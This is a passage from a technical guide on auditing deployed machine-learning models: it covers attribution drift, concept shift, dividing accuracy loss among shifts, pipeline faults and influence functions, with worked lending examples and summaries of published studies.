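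Google Cloud also suggests adding up the attributions of related features, such as the grade, subgrade and purpose of a loan, and monitoring the total. This gives fewer numbers to watch, but it can hide opposite changes within a group. If the two features that swapped ranges were grouped, their average total would not change. Google Cloud's list of common causes of attribution drift includes seasonal changes in users, changes in data sources or logging, and updates to another model that supplies a feature. An auditor should probably rule out a logging change first, since it may be a simple error in the data pipeline.

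Amazon closed Model Monitor, the SageMaker service that runs these checks on a schedule, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features. Classmethod (2026) lists the same date for Clarify, the component that computes the attributions. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source tools and presents them as covering attribution drift, but its migration steps cover only data quality, model quality and bias. The recommended data-quality check calculates the population stability index and KS statistics for each feature separately, so it would miss the product example. A new customer could store the attributions as extra columns and run the same tests on them.

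### The Explanation Shift Detector

Mougan and colleagues use a classifier to compare whole distributions of attributions, much as Rabanser and colleagues did with raw inputs. The auditor uses the deployed model to compute Shapley values for held-out cases from the training period and for the new cases, then trains a second classifier, the detector, to tell the two sets of cases apart using only these values, not the raw inputs.

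The auditor measures the difference by computing the detector's AUC on cases it wasn't trained on. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen new case a higher score than a randomly chosen old one, so 0.5 means it can't distinguish them. If the detector is a logistic regression, its coefficients also show which features' attributions have changed.

Mougan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with the target $x_1x_2+x_3$, raising the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0 to 1. In another experiment, they trained income models on US census data without one ethnic group, then added that group to the new data in growing proportions. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each drift measure and the size of the shift. The last column shows results for boosted trees. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance one distribution's values have to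 move to match the other.

| Measure | Rising correlation between features | Growing share of a new group |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions, classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Attribution ranking, nDCG | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Predictions, Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Inputs, KS test | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |

Only the detector and the measures on predictions scored near the top in both experiments, and the measures on predictions take much less computation. The detector's advantage over the Wasserstein distance on predictions is too small to justify computing Shapley values just to raise an alarm. The low score for a classifier on raw inputs in the first experiment should also be read with some caution, because Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression as their detector, and it can't learn such a change from raw features.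 A high Pearson correlation shows that a measure rises steadily with the shift, but doesn't show that it detects a small shift early.

The stronger reason to use the detector is that it links the shift to particular features and a particular model. When Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature that had no effect on the target, the inputs changed but the attributions and predictions didn't. In another experiment, they trained models on California data from 2014 and applied them to several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. For a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, California in 2018 looked most like the original data and Puerto Rico least. They then refitted the detector on 1,000 resamples from each place and compared its coefficients. For Puerto Rico, place of birth stood out with the income model, and citizenship stood out with a model that predicted employment.

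The AUC also depends on the model and the detector. On one census task it ranged from 0.52 to 0.625 across 42 combinations of the two, so a fixed alert threshold would mean different things for different systems. Decision trees with only one or two levels showed almost no attribution shift, but deeper trees showed some. Mougan and colleagues state that their method can't predict how much accuracy a model loses.

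### Why a pure concept shift leaves attributions unchanged

A short proof shows why no attribution method could fill that gap in general. For a fixed model and fixed background data $B$, the attributions of a case are a function of its inputs alone, $S=\Phi(X;\theta,B)$. Under a pure concept shift, the live inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. For any set $A$ of possible attributions,

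$$P_{\text{live}}(S\in A)=P_{\text{live}}\big(\Phi(X;\theta,B)\in A\big)=P_{\text{train}}\big(\Phi(X;\theta,B)\in A\big)=P_{\text{train}}(S\in A)$$

The correct answer $Y$ does not appear in this equation. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is right 90% of the time, and then every correct answer reverses. The classifier is now right 10% of the time, but the distribution of its attributions is the same. A test for changes in that distribution with a false-alarm rate of 5% would still raise an alarm only 5% of the time. Estimating Shapley values from randomly sampled subsets doesn't help, because the sampling doesn't depend on the correct answers either.

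The factory closure in the first section is a less extreme case. The model predicts default rates of 4% for permanent workers and 12% for temporary ones, with an average of 6%. Relative to that average, a permanent contract has a Shapley value of −2 percentage points and a temporary contract +6. These values stay the same after the factory closes, even though permanent workers now default 16% of the time.

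Attribution drift can also occur when the model makes no errors. If the correct answer in the product example is $x_1x_2$, every prediction stays correct while the mean attributions move from 0 to 0.4. An alarm therefore means that the model is using its features differently on the new cases, and the auditor needs labels to determine whether this does any harm.

Mougan and colleagues show that comparing attributions can reveal a concept shift if a second model is trained on new labels. They generated labels from $x_1^2x_2$ for one period and from $x_1x_2^2$ for the other, with the same input distribution, and trained a model on each. The two models had different attributions, although their inputs, labels and predictions had matching distributions. But this comparison needs labels from the new period, and two models can have different attributions even if nothing in the data has changed.

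### Correlated features and retrained models

When two features carry much the same information, a model can achieve similar accuracy by relying on either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can at once reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in a definite order. If one good model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt-to-income ratio, an accurate ranking has to differ between them. For two perfectly interchangeable features, retraining with a different random seed reverses the order half the time.

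Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, even though real features are rarely perfectly interchangeable. They recommend reporting interchangeable features as tied and averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models, which in their framework reduces ranking reversals to below 1%. They also propose a test of whether the order of two features is reliable, which needs at least five models. The auditor calculates the difference between the two features' attributions in each model, then divides the average difference by its standard error. If the absolute value of the result is below 1.96, the order isn't reliable.

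This objection is weaker for an audit of a single frozen model, whose ranking doesn't change with a random seed. The 25-model average describes what the training procedure usually produces, so it can't explain a particular model's decision. But a lender that retrains every year can easily mistake random variation for attribution drift. Before comparing the rankings of last year's and this year's models, the auditor should retrain each version a few times on its own data to see how much its ranking varies by chance.

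Correlation also causes trouble within a single model. If a program copies missing values from background cases without regard to the known ones, it can create a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience. The Shapley value then partly depends on how the model responds to people who don't exist. The alternative is to average over values that are realistic given the known features, but this can give credit to features that the model ignores. Suppose $f(x)=x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. If both follow a standard normal distribution, $x_2$ on its own predicts an output of $0.8x_2$, so

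$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8x_2-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=0.4x_2$$

An auditor who wants to know which features the model uses should accept the unrealistic combinations. Realistic values are better for finding which features carry information about the prediction, directly or through other features. Mougan and colleagues use realistic feature values to define their Shapley values, but they also rely on a Shapley value of zero for any feature the model ignores, which in general holds only when unrealistic combinations are allowed.

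They compared the two versions on four census tasks, and the detector's AUC differed by about one part in a million. This is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because both the models and the detectors were linear. With a linear model, either version produces linear combinations of the inputs, and a linear detector can largely undo the difference between them.

The choice of background data also affects drift tests. Suppose an auditor recomputes the product example with the live data as background. The average background prediction is now 0.8, so each attribution becomes $\tfrac12(x_1x_2-0.8)$ and its mean returns to 0, although the attributions are still more spread out than in training. The change in the mean disappears with any model, because the attributions of a sample measured against itself must add up to zero on average. An auditor should therefore use the same background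 sample for both periods and record it.

### Explanations that a model's owner can manipulate

The artificial cases also let a dishonest lender hide what its model does. Among the known drawbacks of SHAP, Mougan and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues on fooling such methods. A lender can build a system that detects the unrealistic combinations the program creates and treats them differently from real applicants.

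Suppose a lender decides only by postcode. Its system checks whether each application looks real. If it does, the system uses the postcode rule, and otherwise it returns a constant score $c$. Assume that the check never makes a mistake. When the auditor computes Shapley values, the system applies the postcode rule only to the applicant's complete record and to complete background cases. Every mixture gets $c$. For each of the $p$ features, the formula then reduces to

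$$\phi_j=\frac1p\big[c-v(\varnothing)\big]+\frac1p\big[f(x)-c\big]=\frac{f(x)-v(\varnothing)}{p}$$

With ten features, postcode gets a tenth of the credit, the same as nine features that the lender never uses.

Realistic replacement values make this deception harder because they produce fewer obviously artificial cases for the system to detect. The auditor can also compare real applicants who are nearly identical except for their postcodes, although there may not be many such pairs. Access to the code is better still, because the auditor can look for the check that detects artificial cases. An auditor who can only submit cases and read the scores should treat attributions as evidence supplied by the lender.

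### What an attribution doesn't predict

Applicants often want to know what they could change to get a better decision. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can't reliably show this for flexible models. Suppose a model uses only one feature, debt, and predicts a 10% default risk for an applicant, compared with a background average of 6%. The Shapley value for debt is the difference, 4 percentage points. It would be the same whether slightly more debt raised or lowered this applicant's predicted risk.

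The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the background average. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's function. The background data must include values outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about, and the class of models must be flexible enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can be. Under these conditions, for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, the class contains a model that has both.

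Suppose an auditor uses a feature's attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling risk. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of a correct answer in the two cases. In the worst case over all such models,

$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 50% on both, and the theorem rules out anything better. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues are mistaken when they summarise this work as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist.

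Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst case arises in practice by training ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost all experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and at identifying features to which the output was sensitive. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The results for Integrated Gradients also changed with the baseline, and a baseline of zero was generally worse than one with every feature at its minimum.

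The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which all these methods recover the correct behaviour. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model repeatedly. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether changing one feature within a range $\delta$ can change the output by $\varepsilon$, and the output can't change faster than $L$ times the feature. With $n$ randomly chosen values, the test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

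$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give a sensitivity of $1-0.6^5\approx92\%$. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would need about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%.

Drift tests are less affected by this problem because they don't infer how the model would respond to a changed input. With a frozen model and fixed background data, a shift in the distribution of attributions can come only from a change in the inputs. But the auditor can't use the new scores to advise applicants, or treat a score of zero as proof that a feature doesn't matter. In the product model, a case with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=3$ has zero attribution for both features, yet raising $x_1$ to 1 raises the prediction from 0 to 3. An auditor who wants to know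 whether less debt would have changed a decision should rerun the model with less debt.

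## Finding which change caused a loss of accuracy

Drift in the inputs or the attributions doesn't show that a model has become less accurate. An auditor with live labels can measure the loss of accuracy directly and divide it among the changes that caused it. Without labels, the auditor can only estimate the loss, and the estimate depends on an assumption about what kind of change took place.

### Dividing a loss between two shifts

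Suppose a lender's model uses only the type of employment contract, and predicts that applicants will default if their estimated risk is above 50%. No applicant's estimated risk is that high, so the model predicts that everyone will repay, and its error rate equals the default rate. After deployment, both the mix of contract types and the default rates within them change (the figures are invented).

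| Contract | Share of applicants, before | Share, after | Error rate, before | Error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 75% | 50% | 8% | 15% |
| Temporary | 25% | 50% | 16% | 35% |

The overall error rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The new mix of applicants with the old default rates would give an error of 0.12, so the change in $P(X)$ alone adds 0.02. The old mix with the new default rates would give 0.20, so the change in $P(Y \mid X)$ alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.03 comes from the interaction of the two changes, because defaults rose most among temporary workers, whose share also grew.

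Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide such a loss using Shapley values. The players are distributions instead of features, and the value of a set of players is the change in the model's performance when only those distributions change. With two players there are two orders to average over:

$$\phi_X=\tfrac12(0.12-0.10)+\tfrac12(0.25-0.20)=0.035$$

$$\phi_{Y\mid X}=\tfrac12(0.20-0.10)+\tfrac12(0.25-0.12)=0.115$$

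The shares add up to the full rise of 0.15, and each includes half of the 0.03. A share can be negative if a shift made the model more accurate.

Splitting the 0.03 evenly is a convention. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on validating credit-risk models, uses a fixed order instead. It tests for a change in composition, then for covariate shift, and attributes the rest to degradation of the model. In this example, taking the inputs first would assign 0.02 to the mix of applicants and 0.13 to concept shift. The reverse order would assign 0.05 to the mix of applicants and 0.10 to concept shift.

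When there are many features, the auditor can't calculate these errors group by group. Zhang and colleagues reweight old labelled cases so that they resemble the live ones. The weights come from a classifier that distinguishes old cases from live ones, like the one used to test for drift. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives an old case a 75% probability of being live, that case gets a weight of $0.75/0.25=3$. The weighted average loss estimates the error after a change in $P(X)$ alone. To get the weights for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the auditor compares this classifier with a second one that also takes the label as an input.

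Reweighting shrinks the effective sample size, especially when the two periods differ a lot. In the example, each old loan to a temporary worker gets a weight of 2 and each old loan to a permanent worker gets a weight of 2/3. A standard formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, then gives an effective sample size of 750 for the 1,000 old loans.

### The causal knowledge this requires

The method requires a causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, and data on every variable in it. The distribution of each variable given its direct causes becomes one player. Zhang and colleagues also assume that these distributions can change independently and that every kind of live case already occurred in the old data. The second assumption is needed because reweighting old loans cannot make them represent a type of borrower the lender had never served.

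The choice of graph can change the diagnosis. The recession in the first section raised the default rate from 6% to 12% but left the mix of contracts among defaulters the same. If the auditor's graph has default as the cause of the features, only $P(Y)$ has changed, and it accounts for the whole loss. If the graph has the contract as a cause of default, $P(Y \mid X)$ accounts for almost all of it. The first diagnosis suggests recalibrating the model, and the second suggests retraining it. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues simulated a pure concept shift and reversed the arrow in the graph, the method divided the loss between two distributions instead of assigning it to one.

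Auditors generally can't determine the direction of cause and effect from data alone, but labels from both periods give a clue. If $P(X \mid Y)$ stayed the same while $P(Y \mid X)$ changed, label shift is the simpler explanation.

Zhang and colleagues removed many older patients from US Midwestern hospital data to create a known shift, trained a model on the remaining data to predict deaths in intensive care, and applied it to 250 patients from the South. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this to the age distribution. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining reduced the performance gap by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients or on both datasets together. The demonstration is useful, but the researchers knew in advance that age had shifted, and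 how much of the rise it actually caused is unknown.

They also applied the method to tumour images from five hospitals, where it attributed most of the lost accuracy to $P(X)$. I would trust that result less if a classifier could easily tell the hospitals' images apart, because few images from one hospital could then stand in for another's.

 

Auditors rarely know the true causal graph. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore treats each candidate shift as a hypothesis and tests whether it accounts for the loss in every subgroup, without assuming any candidate is correct. According to *ShapShift* (2026), earlier methods either rely on assumptions about causes or about the structure of the shift, or give only a coarse breakdown. For most lenders, the coarse division into $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ is probably the realistic choice.

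### Finding the features behind a concept shift

If $P(Y \mid X)$ gets most of the loss, the auditor will want to know which features have changed their relation to the answer. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, present a method for this called SGShift, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It keeps the old model fixed and uses live labels to learn a small correction:

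$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\big)=h(X)+\phi(X)^\top\delta$$

Here $h$ is the old model's output. For a yes-or-no answer, the function $g$ converts probabilities to log-odds. In the simplest version, $\phi(X)$ is the list of features, and $\delta$ contains one correction for each. Training minimises the loss on live cases plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_j|\delta_j|$, which sets most corrections to exactly zero. The features with non-zero corrections are the possible causes of the lost accuracy.

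In the factory closure from the first section, only the default rate for permanent workers changed. Without the penalty, the correction for a permanent contract would be

$$\ln\frac{0.16}{0.84}-\ln\frac{0.04}{0.96}\approx1.52$$

and no other feature would need one. Training a second model on the new data and comparing the two would be a more obvious approach, but it needs more live labels, and the errors of both models end up in the comparison.

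Lyu and colleagues add two refinements. One separates mistakes the old model already made in the training period from new ones. The other, SGShift-K, gives every feature a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the answer. SGShift-K selects a feature only if the feature clearly outperforms its copy.

To test the method, Lyu and colleagues changed the relation between the labels and some randomly chosen features in three medical datasets. The table shows results for cases where few features shifted and the deployed model was of a different type from the one that generated the labels. AUC here is the probability that a shifted feature ranks above an unshifted one. The last column shows how many shifted features SGShift-K found when Lyu and colleagues also controlled the false discovery rate.

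| Dataset | AUC, best of three other methods | AUC, SGShift | AUC, SGShift-K | Shifted features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmissions | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 21% |
| COVID-19 hospitalisations | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 74% |
| Hospital costs | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 91% |

The rankings are good, but on the diabetes data the strict version missed about four in five of the shifted features, so an empty result doesn't prove that nothing changed. When more than 60% of the features shifted, SGShift-K still had an AUC of at least 0.82, although the basic version did slightly worse than some simpler methods on the COVID-19 data. On the hospital-cost data, at a false-positive rate of 5%, SGShift-K found over half of the shifted features with 100 live labels and over 85% with 500.

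Lyu and colleagues also ran SGShift on the original data, without artificial changes. Correcting fewer than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance. Reweighting for covariate shift recovered at most 15%, but they suspect that their samples were too small for reweighting to work, so this result doesn't rule out covariate shift. A small correction that restores accuracy also doesn't prove that only a few relations changed, because it could be improving predictions for inputs that the old model had always fitted badly and that have become more common.

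When SGShift was used to compare COVID-19 patients from before and after the Omicron variant, the top-ranked feature was respiratory failure, with a negative correction. This fits doctors' observation that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. SGShift finds differences in prediction, but it can't establish their medical cause.

### Why inputs alone can't reveal accuracy

A lender may have to wait years for such labels, and may want to estimate accuracy sooner from old labelled cases, the model and live inputs. The classifier in the previous section fell from 90% to 10% accuracy when every correct answer reversed, with no change in its inputs. Any estimation method would have the same data whether or not the answers had reversed, so its estimate must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of the two cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under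 Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the related point that more unlabelled data describe the inputs more precisely but can't show how those inputs relate to the labels.

An estimate becomes possible if the auditor assumes something about the shift:

- **Covariate shift.** The auditor reweights old labelled cases to match the live inputs. In the contract example this gives an error of 0.12. The actual error is 0.25, because the default rates changed too.
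- **Label shift.** The auditor works out the new frequency of each answer from the model's outputs. Suppose a model flags 60% of future defaulters and 10% of repayers in old data, and now flags 15% of applicants. If $d$ is the new default rate, then $0.6d+0.1(1-d)=0.15$, so $d=0.10$. The estimated error is $0.4\times0.10+0.1\times0.90=0.13$.
- **Correct probabilities.** If the model's predicted probabilities are still right on average, they imply its error rate. After the factory closure, the model would still imply an error of 6%, while the real default rate is 15%.

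*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) discusses a broader assumption that covers both covariate and label shift. But an auditor can't fully confirm any of these assumptions from live inputs, and so should report the assumption along with the estimate.

### Explanatory Performance Estimation

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, assume that the shift changed the recorded inputs but not the correct answers. For example, a dirty camera lens makes the picture worse but doesn't change the object photographed. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), has three steps.

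The program first matches live cases to old ones by optimal transport, which minimizes the total distance between paired cases. It then gives each live case the label of its old match. For many groups of features, it replaces the live case's values with those of its match, reruns the model, and measures the loss against the assigned label. Finally, it uses Shapley values to divide the estimated change in loss among the features.

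The small model from the first section predicts a loss of 0.8 thousand euros per missed payment. Suppose XPE matches an applicant with three recorded missed payments to an old borrower who had one and cost the lender 1 thousand euros. The model predicts 2.4 for the applicant, so the squared error against the old borrower's loss is $1.4^2=1.96$. With missed payments set back to one, the prediction is 0.8 and the squared error is $0.2^2=0.04$. XPE attributes the whole difference of 1.92 to missed payments.

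If a software fault added two missed payments to the record, this diagnosis is right. But if the applicant really missed three payments and goes on to cost the lender 2.4, the model's prediction was exactly right, and XPE has reported a loss of accuracy that didn't happen.

Decker and colleagues prove that this kind of error in the estimate is at most $2\varepsilon$ when the loss is at most 1. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in the probabilities of the answers when a case moves from its old form to its new one. The proof uses the true transformation between old and new cases, which the matching only approximates in practice.

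XPE can't detect a pure concept shift. The inputs have the same distribution as before, so with enough data each live case gets a nearly identical partner and the estimated change in loss is close to zero. Decker and colleagues offer a variant that uses the model's uncertainty instead of the loss and needs no borrowed labels. They suggest it for shifts that change the answers, but it also uses only inputs, so it can't detect a pure concept shift either.

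The method works best on images. Decker and colleagues applied eight kinds of corruption, such as fog, spatter and brightness changes, to four image datasets. The correlation between XPE's scores and the real effect of shifting pixels back ranged from 0.25 to 0.82. Correlations for two simpler methods based on ordinary attributions were mostly close to zero. Decker and colleagues also removed the 5% of pixels with the highest scores and retrained the model. After this, 20% to 48% of the performance loss caused by the shift remained on three datasets, but 96% remained on chest X-rays.

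The results on tabular data are much weaker. Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the column's average. They tested two models on each of four datasets. The correlation between XPE's score for that column and the real change in loss was between 0.03 and 0.12 in seven of the eight cases, and 0.43 in the other. They describe XPE as the most reliable method they compared, but correlations this low would be of little use to a lender.

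### Telling a population change from a pipeline fault

An auditor without labels has to find out whether the world changed or only the way the system records it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because users listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because the software fails to connect users to their listening records and fills in zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before.

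Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of departures it catches. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to connect for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
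| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds. When it doesn't, the auditor would do better to assume that nothing had changed.

Their own method uses the pipeline's logs, which can show whether a connection failed or how old a stored value was. It reproduces the fault in old labelled data, then reweights those data using features the fault didn't affect. On 12 benchmark datasets with missing values, its estimates of accuracy were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for reweighting and 5.8 for optimal transport. But Leest and colleagues simulated the faults and gave the method information on which ones had occurred. In a 12-week trial on the streaming data, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the rate of departures nearly doubled.

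The same approach can estimate how much each repair would help. In week 6 of the trial, a failed connection to user profiles affected many users, but fixing it would have helped little. Correcting a faulty list of payment types would have helped the most, so an auditor who ranked the faults by size would have chosen the wrong one to fix first.

### Choosing the repair

If the cause is a broken sensor or pipeline, the owner should repair it and keep the model. Retraining on faulty data fits the model to the fault, so its predictions may get worse again once somebody fixes the fault.

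Models that retrain continuously always face this danger. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy et al., 2024) describes it in Meta's advertising models, which predict whether a user will engage with an item. If a corrupted feature makes a prediction too high, the system shows the item more often, and fewer users than expected engage with it. These results enter the training data, so a fault in one feature can lead to label shift and then concept shift.

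Meta gets its labels quickly and raises an alarm when the ratio of predicted to observed engagements moves away from 1. Engineers then measure each feature's importance by replacing it with a default value, and compare that importance with the figure from the same hour on the previous day. They inspect the 30 features whose importance changed most. In 11 test cases, ten of them simulated, this list included 68% of the corrupted features and at least one in every case. Ranking features by changes in their correlation with the predictions found 35% of the corrupted features, and at least one in only half of the cases where this method could be used.

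In the case based on a real fault, corruption made the values of two features that had barely mattered before about 30,000 times larger and lowered the average prediction by 8.8%. These features came first and second in the ranking, and the engineers added a step to the model that rescales such values. Vishnampet and colleagues also tried monitoring changes in importance continuously, but this raised many false alarms because they couldn't easily distinguish corrupted features from label and concept shift. Meta (2024) has since described automatic safeguards that keep abnormal features out of production and affected data out of training.

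For covariate shift, the owner can retrain on old data reweighted to match the new population, or collect more examples of the groups that were rare, as in the intensive-care study. If the model is already accurate for those groups, it needs no repair. For label shift, as in the recession example, recalibration is enough.

Fixing concept shift requires new labels and usually retraining. A correction like SGShift's can help while labels are scarce. Until enough labels arrive, a lender may have to send the affected applications to human reviewers.

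A cause's share of the lost accuracy can differ from the accuracy that a repair would recover. In the contract example, concept shift accounts for 0.115 of the 0.15 rise in error, but retraining the model wouldn't lower its error at all. Even temporary workers' new default rate of 35% is below 50%, so the retrained model would still classify everyone as a repayer and be wrong for a quarter of them. Retraining would correct the predicted risks, which matters if the lender uses them to set interest rates. To make fewer classification errors, the lender would need features that distinguish defaulters from repayers with the same type of contract.

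## Tracing a prediction back to training examples

An auditor who has found a failure, such as a group of applicants whose defaults the model no longer predicts, first expresses it as a query, which is a single number $q(\theta)$ that depends on the model's parameters. For a loan model, the query could be one applicant's predicted risk or the average loss over all permanent workers who defaulted. For a language model, it is usually the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt, but it can also be the strength of a concept in the model's activations, measured with a probe.

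Sometimes the behaviour is a tendency that no single answer captures. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an open-source attribution library of the same name, describes a way to trace such behaviour. The auditor generates several answers to a prompt and has another language model score how strongly each one shows the behaviour. The query weights each answer's log-probability by how far that answer's score is above or below the group's average.

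### Deriving the influence function

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters after training on all $n$ examples, and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ the parameters after retraining without example $i$. The leave-one-out effect of that example is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=q(\hat\theta)-q(\hat\theta_{-i})$$

With this sign convention, a positive effect means the example raises the query, as the first lender's record of two missed payments did in the first section, with an effect of +0.8. If the query is a loss, a positive effect means the example does harm. Other conventions are common. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) subtract in the opposite order in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. An auditor who combines results from several tools should therefore check each tool's sign convention on an example whose effect is known.

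The influence function estimates this effect without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into modern machine learning from statistics. The derivation changes the weight of an example slightly instead of deleting it. Write $l_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$, and give that example an extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\big[L(\theta)+\epsilon\,l_i(\theta)\big]$$

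Each example already has a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss $L$. Setting $\epsilon=0$ therefore gives the deployed model, and $\epsilon=-1/n$ deletes the example. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla L\big(\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big)+\epsilon\,\nabla l_i\big(\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big)=0$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\big[\nabla^2L+\epsilon\,\nabla^2l_i\big]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla l_i=0$$

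At $\epsilon=0$ only the Hessian $H=\nabla^2L(\hat\theta)$ remains in the brackets. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and solving for the derivative requires its inverse:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla l_i(\hat\theta)$$

Deleting the example changes $\epsilon$ by $-1/n$, so the parameters move by about $\tfrac1nH^{-1}\nabla l_i$. The last step projects this movement onto the query's gradient, which shows how much of it affects the query:

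$$\mathrm{LOO}_i\approx-\frac1n\,\nabla q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla l_i(\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla l_i$ is large for examples that the model fits badly and that strongly affect its parameters. The inverse Hessian amplifies this effect in directions where the rest of the data only weakly constrains the parameters. An example with a large gradient can still have no influence on the query if it changes only parameters that the query doesn't depend on.

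The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, that the Hessian is invertible, and that deleting an example is a small enough change for a linear approximation. It also requires a loss that is twice differentiable in the parameters. Decision-tree models, which are common in lending, don't meet this requirement, so an auditor has to use a different method or retrain them.

### A regression with three points

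A small regression shows how far the estimate can be from the truth. Fit a line through the origin, $y=wx$, to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6), with half the squared error as the loss. The slope is

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2}=\frac{1+4+18}{1+4+9}=\frac{23}{14}\approx1.643$$

Let the query be the slope itself, so its gradient is 1. The Hessian is $14/3$. The model predicts 4.929 for the third point, an error of 1.071, so the gradient of that point's loss is $-3\times1.071=-3.214$. The formula gives

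$$-\frac13\times\frac{3}{14}\times(-3.214)\approx0.230$$

It predicts that removing (3,6) lowers the slope by 0.230. Retraining on the other two points lowers it by 0.643, to exactly 1.

| Point | Effect by the formula | Effect by retraining | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | −0.046 | −0.049 | 1/14 |
| (2,2) | −0.184 | −0.257 | 4/14 |
| (3,6) | +0.230 | +0.643 | 9/14 |

The gap comes from the point's leverage, which is its share of the total curvature, $x_i^2/\sum x^2$. The formula divides the pull of 3.214 by a curvature of 14. But 9 of those 14 belong to the point itself and disappear with it, so the correct divisor is 5. In linear regression the true effect is always the estimate divided by one minus the leverage, here $0.230/(1-9/14)=0.643$. (That the slope also falls by 9/14 is a coincidence.)

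A single record in a dataset of a million usually has very little leverage, so the estimate is usually close to the true effect. It is inaccurate for rare kinds of case. The first lender's exceptional record was the only one with any missed payments, and the formula estimates its effect at 0.16 when the true effect is 0.8. For the second lender's four records, the formula estimates 0.04 each, close to their true individual effects of 0.05, but these estimates add up to only 0.16, while the group's true effect is 0.8.

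The three estimates in the table add up to zero. This happens for any query at a true minimum of the training loss, because the examples' loss gradients sum to zero there. Even in a sound dataset, some examples will raise the query's value and others will lower it, so a positive score on its own isn't a sign of a faulty record.

Koh and Liang also derive a version of the formula for changing an example instead of deleting it, which replaces $\nabla l_i$ with the difference between the new and old gradients. Suppose the 6 was a typing error for 3. The gradient of the corrected point is 5.786, the difference is 9, and the formula predicts that the slope falls by $9/14$, to 1. Retraining gives exactly this slope, because correcting $y$ leaves the curvature unchanged. An auditor who suspects a wrong label can therefore get a better estimate by calculating the effect of correcting the label than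 by calculating the effect of deleting the example.

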